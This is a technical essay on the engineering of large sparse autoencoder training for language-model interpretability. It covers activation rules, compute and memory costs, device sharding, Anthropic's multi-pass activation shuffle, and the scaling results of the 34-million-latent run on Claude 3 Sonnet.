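# Engineering the training of very large sparse autoencoders

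## What a sparse autoencoder training run must store, move and compute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow neural network trained to break the internal signals of another network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual entries of an activation often have no single meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This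 can work because any one input contains only a few of the concepts. An SAE learns a large dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them.

The first dictionaries were small. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They estimated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as a 10,000-neuron layer, with 1 million entries, would have about 20 billion parameters and could plausibly take more compute to train than the language model had. By the middle of 2024, two companies had trained much wider ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024)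 at OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4, for 40 billion tokens. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on the open Gemma 2 models, the widest with about a million entries.

The training recipes differ. DeepMind trained on batches of 4,096 tokens and OpenAI mostly on batches of 131,072, and each of the three companies used a different rule for making the dictionary sparse. Some of these choices follow from what the hardware can hold and move, while others concern the quality of the dictionary. Telling them apart requires counting what a training step must store, move and compute.

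### The network and its loss

Let d be the length of the activation vector x, and n the number of entries in the dictionary, also called its width. The entries are latents (Anthropic's papers call them features). The SAE has an encoder, which turns x into n latent values z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

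Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix and one column of the decoder matrix, both of length d. The dot product of the encoder row with the activation, plus a bias, gives the latent's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero. The decoder column is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction when it is active.

The vector b_pre is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. Templeton and colleagues did not subtract an offset before encoding. Lieberum and colleagues trained with one and afterwards merged it into the encoder's bias c, since W(x − b_pre) + c equals Wx + (c − Wb_pre). During training, the offset requires one extra matrix product per step.

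The main term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over the batch. This term alone does not encourage sparsity. With more latents than input dimensions, the network could copy its input perfectly while activating a large share of the latents on every token, and those latents would be useless for interpretation.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The oldest remedy combines a ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero, with a penalty on the sum of the latents:

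$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Because the latents are non-negative, the sum is their L1 norm. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off, and the number of active latents per token (L0) results from training. L0 averaged fewer than 300 in the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues. The penalty switches off superfluous latents, but it also pulls every active latent toward zero, which makes reconstructions too weak. Halving the encoder weights and doubling the decoder weights also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues held every decoder column at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each latent in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

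TopK drops the penalty and fixes the count:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders, keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error alone, so there is no λ to tune. Whoever trains the SAE chooses k directly, and every token has the same small number of active latents, but finding them requires a comparison across the whole dictionary for each token.

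JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. With H the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, the rule and its loss are

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(a) = a \cdot H(a - \theta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where ‖z‖₀ counts the active latents. The difficulty is that a slight change in θ almost never changes which latents are active, so the loss has a zero gradient with respect to the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, put a substitute gradient in its place for pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and they prove that the batch average of this substitute estimates the true gradient of the expected loss.

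Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1, and the 0.3 is noise. A ReLU passes 5, 2 and 0.3. Lowering the biases by 0.5 removes the noise but leaves 4.5 and 1.5, both too small. TopK with k = 2 returns 5 and 2, and so does JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5. If the next token contains three real concepts, TopK still returns two latents, while JumpReLU can return three.

ReLU and JumpReLU treat each latent separately, whereas TopK requires a partial sort over all n latents, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite as a disadvantage. For their own TopK baselines, they used an approximate selection that gave similar results and ran much faster. Under all three rules, the encoder has to compute every pre-activation before it can set any latent to zero.

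### Counting the arithmetic

Each training step runs a forward pass to compute the reconstruction and the loss, runs a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss for every SAE parameter, and then updates those parameters. The language model stays frozen. Nearly all the arithmetic is in matrix products. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, gives the standard operation count. Multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix takes about 2BDF operations, one multiplication and one addition for each combination of indices. In an SAE, the three dimensions are always the batch size B, the activation length d and the width n, so each of the six matrix products in a step takes about 2dn operations per token.

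| Product | What it multiplies | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | activations (B × d) by encoder weights (d × n) | pre-activations (B × n) |
| Decoder forward | latents (B × n) by decoder weights (n × d) | reconstructions (B × d) |
| Decoder weight gradient | latents (n × B) by reconstruction errors (B × d) | one gradient per decoder weight (n × d) |
| Latent gradient | reconstruction errors (B × d) by decoder weights (d × n) | one gradient per latent and token (B × n) |
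| Encoder weight gradient | pre-activation gradients (n × B) by activations (B × d) | one gradient per encoder weight (n × d) |
| Input-side gradient | pre-activation gradients (B × n) by encoder weights (n × d) | gradients at the input (B × d), which sum to the gradient of b_pre |

The total is about 12nd operations per token. The last product is needed only for the offset b_pre, because no gradient has to pass back into the frozen language model. An SAE without the offset needs five products and 10nd operations. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse computation can save up to a factor of six, which is consistent with this count if one product stays dense and the other five require almost no computation.

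For example, with n = 2^20 (1,048,576 latents) and d = 4,096, each product takes 8.6 billion operations per token, and a full step takes about 52 billion per token. Training on 16 billion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. An NVIDIA H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, would need nearly ten days at peak speed. Templeton and colleagues point out that compute grows with the product of width and number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples the compute.

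### Counting the memory

The two weight matrices hold 2 × n × d numbers, which is 8.6 billion parameters in the same example. The biases add only about a million. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, one copy of the parameters takes 34 GB.

Besides the parameters, training must store their gradient, which is the same size. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, also stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square (the first and second moments). The parameters, gradients and moments together take about 137 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

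This figure depends on the training recipe. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights because it made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. This fifth copy brings the total to 172 GB. Lieberum and colleagues set Adam's first averaging coefficient to zero, which makes the first moment equal to the latest gradient, so an implementation doesn't need to store it separately.

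The pre-activations need additional memory, which grows with the batch size. Stored as a dense array of B × n 32-bit numbers, they take 17 GB for a batch of 4,096 tokens and 550 GB for a batch of 131,072. At the larger batch size, they take more memory than the dictionary and its optimiser state combined.

### Steps limited by arithmetic and steps limited by moving data

An accelerator must fetch numbers from memory before it can compute on them. Fetching and computation can mostly overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long an operation takes. How To Scale Your Model calls an operation compute-bound when arithmetic is slower and communication-bound when data movement is slower. An operation is compute-bound when its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, is above a break-even point. For matrix products in 16-bit precision, that point is about 240 operations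 per byte on Google's TPU v5e and close to 300 on an H100.

The intensity of a product with dimensions B, D and F is BDF / (BD + DF + BF), which is roughly B when B is much smaller than D and F. Intensity grows with the batch because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to every token. With B = 4,096 and the example dictionary, the intensity is about 2,000, well within the compute-bound range. But if 32 devices split that batch evenly, each has 128 tokens and an intensity of about 124, and its arithmetic units are idle more than half the time.

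Memory bandwidth limits the Adam update at any batch size, because the update reads four numbers and writes three for each parameter, with only a few operations in between. In the example it moves 240 GB, which takes 72 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. The matrix products for a batch of 4,096 tokens take about 210 milliseconds at peak speed, so the update adds up to a third to the step time. For a batch of 131,072 tokens, the products take 6.8 seconds and the update adds about one percent. No single H100 could hold this SAE, but splitting it evenly over several divides both times by the same factor. Large batches therefore use the hardware more efficiently, regardless of how they affect what the dictionary learns.

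### Splitting the work across devices

Engineers usually divide a model across chips because its arrays do not fit in the memory of one chip, as How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* explains. Two operations then account for most of the communication between chips. In an all-gather, each chip starts with one piece of an array and ends with the whole array. In an all-reduce, each chip starts with an array of the same shape and ends with the sum of all the arrays.

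Data parallelism splits the batch across devices. Each device keeps a copy of the entire SAE and computes a gradient for every parameter from its share of the tokens. An all-reduce then sums the gradients so that all copies make the same update. Data parallelism alone cannot train an SAE that is too large for one device. The devices must also exchange the full gradient at every step, 34 GB in the example, regardless of batch size.

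Tensor sharding divides the dictionary across devices. Each device holds some of the latents, with their encoder rows, decoder columns, gradients and Adam moments, and processes the whole batch for them. With eight devices, each holds 17 GB of the 137 GB. If the devices have loaded different parts of the batch, an all-gather first gives every device all of it. Each device then computes its own latents and their contribution to the reconstruction, and an all-reduce sums the contributions. Each array in that sum has B × d entries, or 67 MB for 4,096 tokens at 32 bits, about 1/500 the size of the full gradient. In the backward pass, each device keeps the gradients for its own weights. Lieberum and colleagues describe the communication between devices as minimal under tensor sharding, and the all-reduce of full gradients under data parallelism as resource-intensive.

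The ratio between the sizes of the two messages is 2n/B, so the advantage shrinks as the batch size B grows. It falls from about 500 to 16 when the batch grows to 131,072 tokens.

*How To Scale Your Model* works through an example that also applies to the decoder. Two chips split a matrix product along the dimension it sums over, each computes its half, and they exchange partial results. At the speeds in that example, the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange once the summed dimension exceeds 8,755. In an SAE's decoder that dimension is n, the number of latents, and a million latents is about 120 times the threshold. The margin shrinks with more devices, because each does less arithmetic while the message stays about the same size.

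TopK makes it harder to split the latents across devices. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each device can determine which of its own latents are active without information from the others. TopK needs the k largest latents in the whole dictionary, which may be on any device, so Gao and colleagues had to add an all-gather to the forward pass to find them. This extra communication at the largest widths makes it unlikely that hardware efficiency was the only reason to use TopK.

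### Bytes per token

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. A token of text takes about 2 bytes, enough to number 65,536 different tokens (larger vocabularies need somewhat more). The activation for that token, with d = 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, takes 8,192 bytes, or 4,096 times as much. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) had this same ratio in *Llama Scope*, where they trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Eight billion tokens are 16 GB of text and 66 TB of activations. Storing the activations at 32 bits doubles their size.

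These bytes have to arrive as fast as the SAE processes them. Each activation takes up 2d bytes and requires 12nd operations, or 6n operations per byte regardless of d. An H100 at peak speed would therefore read about 160 MB per second while training a million latents and about 5 GB per second while training 32,768, so narrower dictionaries need faster data loading. He and colleagues, whose SAEs had about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, likewise report that data loading quickly becomes the main bottleneck.

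Producing the activations also takes compute. A forward pass through a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 16 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training an SAE with 32,768 latents on the activations takes 1.6 billion operations per token, a tenth as many. With a million latents, the SAE takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass. The comparison is rough, since the language model can stop at the layer under study, but it shows that which step needs more compute depends on the width of the dictionary.

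### Four engineering problems

At this scale, the first problem is supplying the activations. A laboratory can run the language model once and store its activations, which takes tens of terabytes for each layer, or it can generate them during training, which repeats the forward pass in every new run. Repeating the forward pass takes more compute for larger language models. Goodfire modified an inference server, software built to run language models efficiently, and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

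The activations also need shuffling. They leave the language model in the order of the text, and those from the same document resemble one another. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), an SAE trained without shuffling may learn spurious patterns that depend on the order. The shuffle has to happen after the language model has processed the text, because each activation depends on the text before it. By then the data is thousands of times larger than the original tokens.

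The dictionary takes up 137 GB or more, so it must be split across several devices. How best to split it depends on the activation rule, the batch size and the links between the machines.

The remaining problem is that a dense step multiplies by every zero in z, and with k = 32 and a million latents, 99.997 percent of the entries are zeros. It also does the full computation for dead latents, those that have stopped activating, which made up most of the dictionary in Anthropic's 34-million-latent run on Claude 3 Sonnet. Five of the six products could in principle skip the inactive latents, and OpenAI wrote sparse kernels (low-level accelerator routines) to do so. The encoder's forward product must include every latent because its output determines which ones are active.

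## Anthropic's shuffle of 100 terabytes of activations

If an SAE were trained on activations in text order, each batch would contain activations from only a few passages. A batch of 4,096 tokens might hold four passages of 1,024 tokens each, and its gradient would represent those four passages much better than it represented the whole dataset.

The SAE's loss scores each token separately, so training doesn't require neighbouring tokens to stay together. Engineers can therefore mix activations from many passages before forming batches. Mixing doesn't change the average gradient over the dataset, but it makes each batch's gradient a less noisy estimate of that average.

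### How correlation shrinks a batch

Suppose a batch of B tokens consists of B/m contexts (passages that the language model reads separately), with m tokens from each. Take any quantity that training averages over the batch, such as one entry of the gradient, and let σ² be its variance from token to token. Tokens from different contexts are independent, while any two tokens from the same context have correlation r. The sum over one context then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², which is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances. Adding the B/m contexts and dividing by B² gives the variance of the batch average:

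$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big]$$

An average over B independent tokens would have variance σ²/B. The correlated batch is therefore as noisy as an independent batch of size

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0 the effective batch is B, and with r = 1 it is B/m, because each context then counts as a single token. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when contexts are long. At r = 0.05, a batch of 4,096 tokens with 1,024 from each context is worth about 79 independent tokens. A batch of 131,072 tokens with 64 from each context, the batch size and context length that OpenAI used, would be worth about 31,600 if nobody shuffled it. The values of r in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

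| Batch size | Tokens per context | Effective batch, r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 365 | 79 | 20 |
| 8,192 | 250 | 2,350 | 609 | 161 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 80,400 | 31,600 | 9,640 |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 11,700 | 2,510 | 638 |

Taking more tokens from the same contexts hardly helps, and the SAE still has to do the full computation for each one. As m grows, the effective batch size approaches the number of contexts divided by r, so four contexts at r = 0.05 can never be equivalent to more than 80 independent tokens, however long they are.

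A single r is a simplification, because nearby tokens resemble each other more than distant ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between standardised activations at two positions of the same context, as a function of the distance τ between them. In Gemma 2 9B, this autocorrelation c(τ) decays slowly with distance, and more slowly in deep layers than in early ones. They also found that SAE latents from deeper layers stay active over longer stretches of text. If c depends only on distance, the r in the formula is its average over all pairs of positions:

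$$r = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{\tau=1}^{m-1} (m-\tau)\,c(\tau)$$

Shuffling should therefore matter more for an SAE on a deep layer than for one on an early layer. r should also be higher in contexts of 64 tokens, where all pairs of tokens are close together, than in contexts of 1,024, so using the same r for both makes the short contexts look somewhat better than they are.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80 percent of its variance. The value of r can still be much lower than 0.8, because a combination of 500 vectors can reproduce most of an activation even when each of them resembles it only slightly. The paper also found that the autocorrelation varies with position in the text, so even the average over distances is an approximation.

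Strictly speaking, training is affected by the correlation between gradients, which differs from latent to latent. A latent for commas activates on scattered tokens in almost any text. A latent for contract law may activate on hundreds of tokens in one context and on none in the next thousand contexts, so an unshuffled batch gives it either many similar examples or none. This may be related to Bricken and colleagues' observation that using too many tokens per context affects how many latents die during training. They also list repeated passes over the same data as a factor, and found it important never to train on the same activation twice.

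Correlation between successive batches causes a separate problem. The trading firm Jane Street's blog post *how to shuffle a big dataset* gives the example of a classifier that trains on 50,000 pictures of cats followed by 50,000 pictures of dogs. The classifier first learns that everything is a cat, then that everything is a dog, and loses most of the finer distinctions. The order matters because updating on x and then y generally produces different weights than updating on y and then x. A larger batch reduces the noise within a step but does not help much if the next thousand steps all draw on similar text.

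### From one GPU to a thousand jobs

The training data for Anthropic's first SAEs fit on a single GPU, so shuffling it was trivial. When the data outgrew memory, Anthropic considered a distributed shuffle that would scale to petabytes, but chose a method that was faster to implement. The team's general policy was to hold back on infrastructure until a research idea had shown some success, since many ideas fail.

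The quick method divided the output among K jobs. The engineers generated one permutation of the whole dataset, which assigned every activation its place in the shuffled order. Each job then read all of the training data, kept the activations that belonged in its 1/K of the output, and wrote them out in the new order. The jobs did not have to exchange any data. The shuffle took hours at first and days later on.

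The total amount of data read grows with the square of the dataset's size. If a job can hold M bytes in memory, a dataset of D bytes needs D/M jobs. Each job reads the whole dataset, so together they read D²/M bytes. With 100 GB of memory per job, 100 TB of activations requires 1,000 jobs and 100 petabytes of reading. At an assumed 1 GB per second, each job would take about 28 hours to read the dataset.

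Each job could avoid the redundant reading by fetching only its own activations, but these are scattered across the dataset, and fetching small records from random places is extremely slow. Jane Street timed both kinds of access on 220 million examples of 9 KB each, stored in compressed files. Reading them in order took 7.3 hours, while reading them one at a time in random order would have taken 2.75 years. With uncompressed files on local solid-state drives, random access was still 48 times slower. Anthropic's activations took only 1 KB each, which should make random access even less attractive, since a drive takes about as long to find a small record as a large one.

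Anthropic says the figure of 100 TB, or 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, dates from its work on *Towards Monosemanticity*. The activation size is consistent with that paper, since 512 neurons at 16 bits each take 1,024 bytes, but the number of activations is not. Bricken and colleagues describe a dataset of 10 billion activations, which would take about 10 TB at that precision, and they trained on just over 8 billion of them. In their paper, 100 billion is the number of tokens they used to train the language model.

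The two accounts may differ by a factor of ten because Anthropic's engineers counted activations before sampling. Bricken and colleagues ran the language model on 40 million contexts, collected the activation of every token, and then sampled 250 from each context. If the contexts averaged 2,500 tokens, there would have been 100 billion activations before sampling. The team may also have stored data for several models or experiments. Anthropic does not specify what the 100 TB contained, so the difference remains unexplained.

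Drawing only 250 tokens from each long context reduces correlation by lowering m, but the language model still has to process the whole context, so the team computes activations it then discards. Most of the reduction in correlation comes from the shuffle. Without it, a batch of 8,192 tokens would come from about 33 contexts. After a full shuffle of 10 billion activations, a batch contains on average less than one pair of tokens from the same context.

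### The multi-pass shuffle

Anthropic's engineers took their replacement from the Jane Street post and extended it. The post's algorithm reads the data in order and appends each item to one of M piles, chosen at random. It then loads each pile into memory, shuffles it and appends it to the output. It reads and writes only in long sequential runs.

The result is a true random permutation. Assigning every item a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by that number would give a fair shuffle. With 1,000 piles, choosing a pile for each item is equivalent to sorting by the first three decimal digits, and shuffling within the piles is equivalent to sorting by the remaining digits.

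Random piles differ slightly in size, and the largest has to fit in memory, so the average pile must be slightly smaller than the available memory. The standard deviation of the number of activations in a pile is just under the square root of the average number. A 100 GB pile holds 100 million activations of 1 KB each, so the standard deviation is about 10,000 activations, or 10 MB. Jane Street suggests six standard deviations of headroom, which is 60 MB here.

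In Anthropic's version, one pass consists of the following steps:

1. Split the dataset among N jobs, so that each job reads 1/N of it.
2. Each job shuffles its part in memory.
3. Each job writes its part out as K files of equal size, each with 1/(NK) of the data.
4. Group the files by number. The first files from all N jobs together contain the activations for the first 1/K of the final order, the second files those for the second 1/K, and so on.

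Each group still needs shuffling internally, because the activations from one job sit together in one file, but no activation has to move between groups. One pass has therefore replaced a shuffle of the whole dataset with K independent shuffles, each 1/K the size. (Anthropic's description gives the number of remaining shuffles as N, apparently by mistake, since K files per job make K groups.) If a group fits in one machine's memory, that machine can finish shuffling it. Otherwise the group goes through another pass.

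Anthropic's shuffle differs mathematically from Jane Street's algorithm in a small way. Because Anthropic's files have equal sizes, every group receives exactly the same number of activations from every job, whereas in a uniformly random permutation those numbers would vary. This spreads the activations slightly more evenly than chance would, which should not harm training.

Anthropic illustrates the method with jobs that hold 100 GB in memory and write one hundred files of 1 GB. Every pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller, so one pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB, three can shuffle 1 PB and four can shuffle 100 PB. For a dataset of 100 TB, the three passes work out as follows:

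| Pass | Data to shuffle at the start | What the jobs do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one set of 100 TB | 1,000 jobs each shuffle 100 GB and write 100 files | 100 groups of 1 TB |
| Second | 100 groups of 1 TB | 10 jobs per group each shuffle 100 GB and write 100 files | 10,000 groups of 10 GB |
| Third | 10,000 groups of 10 GB | each group fits in memory, and one job shuffles it | nothing |

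Each pass reads and writes the dataset once, so the three passes read 300 TB in total, compared with 100 PB for the older method. They also write 300 TB, compared with 100 TB for the older method, but the total traffic is still about 170 times smaller. The number of passes is one plus the logarithm of D/M to base K, rounded up. A dataset ten times as large would still need only three passes, while the older method would have to read a hundred times as much data as before.

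Using more files per job can save a pass. With 1,000 files of 100 MB, the first pass would leave groups of 100 GB, which fit in memory, so two passes would be enough. The limit is the number of files a job can keep open and write to efficiently.

Jane Street describes two more ways to reduce the work, which would also suit activations. The program that produces the data can distribute it among the piles as it writes, so the first pass adds almost no work. The program that consumes the data can shuffle each pile when it loads it, which removes the last pass. In the 100 TB example, only the middle pass would then require extra reading and writing.

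Anthropic says that after the change, shuffling became fast and reliable enough that the team stopped thinking about it. The engineers add that better approaches and faster implementations certainly exist.

### How thorough the shuffle has to be

Google DeepMind did much less shuffling for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations into buckets of about a million and shuffled only within each bucket. A bucket is roughly 14 GB for Gemma 2 9B at 32-bit precision, so one machine can shuffle it in memory. They speculate that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the results significantly, but they did not check this systematically.

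The formula for the effective batch supports their guess, at least within a single batch. When a batch of B tokens is drawn at random from a bucket of S tokens, each token is batched with an average of (B − 1)(m − 1)/(S − 1) other tokens from its own context, and this number replaces m − 1 in the formula. With DeepMind's batches of 4,096 tokens, and assuming 1,024 tokens from each context, the average is about four instead of 1,023. At r = 0.05, the effective batch is then about 3,390, compared with 79 without shuffling and 4,096 with a perfect shuffle.

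When contexts are long, larger batches need a wider shuffle. With the same bucket and 131,072 tokens per batch, each token would have 134 companions from the same context, and the effective batch would be about 17,000 tokens, or 13 percent of the nominal size. To keep the reduction in effective batch size near 10 percent at r = 0.05, a bucket should hold about 2 million activations for the smaller batch size and 67 million for the larger. At 8 KB per activation, that is 17 GB and 550 GB.

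This calculation leaves out the correlation between batches. One bucket supplies about 244 consecutive batches of 4,096, all from the same thousand or so contexts. Jane Street's rule of thumb is that a local shuffle suffices when correlations in the data span far fewer examples than the shuffle covers. A context of 1,024 tokens meets that condition in a bucket of a million. The condition fails if a dataset lists all its French documents before its German ones, because every bucket would then contain a single language. Engineers can prevent this with little compute by shuffling whole documents as text and leaving only the mixing of tokens from different contexts for later.

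Others have chosen the same buffer size as DeepMind. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), shuffling in a buffer of 1,000,000 tokens mixes the sequences reasonably uniformly and avoids storing the activations. This is a judgement, and the paper does not compare SAEs trained with different buffer sizes.

Researchers have measured the effects of partial shuffling on other kinds of networks. *Corgi^2* (2023) reports that CorgiPile, which loads random blocks of stored data into a buffer and shuffles them there, matches a full shuffle when the buffer holds about 2 percent of the dataset. It also tested buffers as small as 0.25 percent on image classifiers and found that smaller blocks improved training for a given buffer size. A block in these tests corresponds to a context in SAE training. DeepMind's buckets hold a million activations, only about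 0.01 percent of 8 billion, but the number of separate contexts in a bucket is probably a better comparison than the percentage, because that number limits correlation within a batch. A bucket with a thousand contexts may be adequate no matter how large the dataset is.

The closest thing to a direct test of shuffling on SAEs comes from end-to-end training, which cannot use shuffled activations. This method inserts the SAE's reconstructions into the language model and penalises changes in the model's predictions. Each context has to stay whole because those predictions depend on the preceding tokens. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) used this kind of loss to briefly fine-tune SAEs already trained on shuffled activations. It compared batches of two and 32 contexts, each 1,024 tokens long, over 25 million tokens. The scores on SAEBench, a set of tests of how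 useful an SAE's latents are, differed only slightly.

Under the formula, the effective sizes of those two batches differ 16-fold for any r (about 39 and 630 at r = 0.05). This difference hardly mattered, which is some evidence that SAEs tolerate correlated batches. But 25 million tokens is a small fraction of a training run, the dictionaries had already formed on shuffled data, and neither arm of the experiment used shuffled activations.

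Karvonen also trained SAEs end to end from the start, on 500 million unshuffled tokens with one context per batch. They scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests than SAEs trained mainly on reconstruction error, although both affected the language model's predictions about equally. He suggests that correlation within batches may be responsible and that larger batches might help. He cites Gemma Scope in support of shuffling, but DeepMind only guessed at the effect of a perfect shuffle there and did not test it. His own comparison does not settle the matter either, because the SAEs trained on reconstruction error apparently saw the same data in the same unshuffled order. The lack of shuffling can by itself explain the end-to-end SAEs' lower scores only if it harms end-to-end training more than ordinary training.

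## Anthropic's 34-million-latent run on Claude 3 Sonnet

A scalable shuffle and tensor sharding let Anthropic train SAEs on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on residual stream activations from the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Bricken and colleagues had instead used the neurons of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.

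The team switched from the MLP layer to the residual stream partly because the residual stream is narrower, so an SAE takes less compute to train. They also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. A model may also spread one concept over several layers, and the residual stream adds up the contributions of all the layers before it.

Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, the hardware or the number of training tokens, so outsiders can only guess what resources the run needed. If d were 4,096, as in the earlier example, the widest SAE would have 275 billion parameters. Its parameters, gradients and Adam moments would take 4.4 TB, the total memory of 55 H100s. Anthropic therefore had to split this SAE across devices, whatever the value of d.

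### The L1 recipe

Anthropic had described its training recipe a month earlier in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. The recipe combined a ReLU with an L1 penalty and scaled all activations by one constant, so that the same penalty coefficient λ had the same meaning for different language models. λ rose from zero to 5 over the first 5 percent of training, and the learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵ by default, fell to zero over the last fifth.

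Batches had 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Anthropic believed both were below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches hardly reduce the number of steps needed. The default of 200,000 steps amounts to about 410 or 820 million tokens, depending on the batch size, but Anthropic adjusted the number of steps to fit each run's compute budget.

### Dividing a compute budget

The compute C of a run is proportional to the number of latents n times the number of steps S, so a given compute budget allows a wide SAE with a short run or a narrow one with a long run. Each SAE was trained on its data only once, so more steps also required more activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs at many combinations of n and S and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each budget.

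The best values of both followed approximate power laws:

$$n^* \propto C^{a}, \qquad S^* \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponents must sum to 1 because n times S must grow in proportion to the budget. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so a was slightly above one half. If a were 0.55, for example, a budget 100 times as large would allow 12.6 times the latents and 7.9 times the steps. Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run, and they warned that the trend might change at higher budgets.

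The sweep used a single learning rate. The team then tried several learning rates at the best combinations and found that the optimum fell roughly as a power law in compute. They extrapolated this trend to the large runs and tested a narrow range around the predicted value. This approach saved many expensive runs, but the best split might have been different if they had tuned the learning rate at every combination. Anthropic gave the same warning about an earlier sweep on a four-layer model.

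The method is also meant to minimize loss for a fixed compute budget, so a run may stop while the loss is still falling. Gao and colleagues also fitted a scaling law of this kind, and another for the loss at convergence.

### Live and dead latents

With an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token, all three SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million sampled tokens. The number of live latents follows from the dead shares they reported:

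| Latents | Dead share | Live latents | Extra live latents per latent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million | |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 0.54 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 0.31 |

The widest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

Under this recipe, a dead latent has almost no way to recover. If a latent is zero on every token in a batch, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, so its encoder row, decoder column and bias all receive zero gradient. The language model is frozen and the encoder subtracts no learned offset, so once Adam's momentum has faded, the latent's pre-activation for a given token stays the same, and only a new kind of text could activate it.

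A dense training step computes dead latents in full, so by the end of the widest run about 65 percent of the SAE's arithmetic and optimiser memory did nothing to lower the loss. The share over the whole run depends on when the latents died, which Anthropic did not report.

The number of live latents also predicts which concepts a dictionary covers. Templeton and colleagues checked whether each SAE had latents for specific chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent roughly coincided across the three SAEs once the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, the frequency that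 gives an even chance is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the widest SAE had. Templeton and colleagues also reason that if a latent needs a fixed number of examples to form, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute would then grow with the square of the number of latents, so a run with a billion live latents would need about 7,000 times the compute of the widest run if the same share of latents were dead. They think their dictionary was probably orders of magnitude too small. For example, Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

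A threshold this low also makes the test for dead latents less reliable. A latent that activates on average once in 12 million tokens, independently each time, has a 43 percent chance of staying inactive throughout a sample of 10 million. Some of the 22 million latents that failed the test may therefore represent rare concepts. But a latent for a rare name probably also activates weakly on related text, which would make it less likely to be mistaken for dead.

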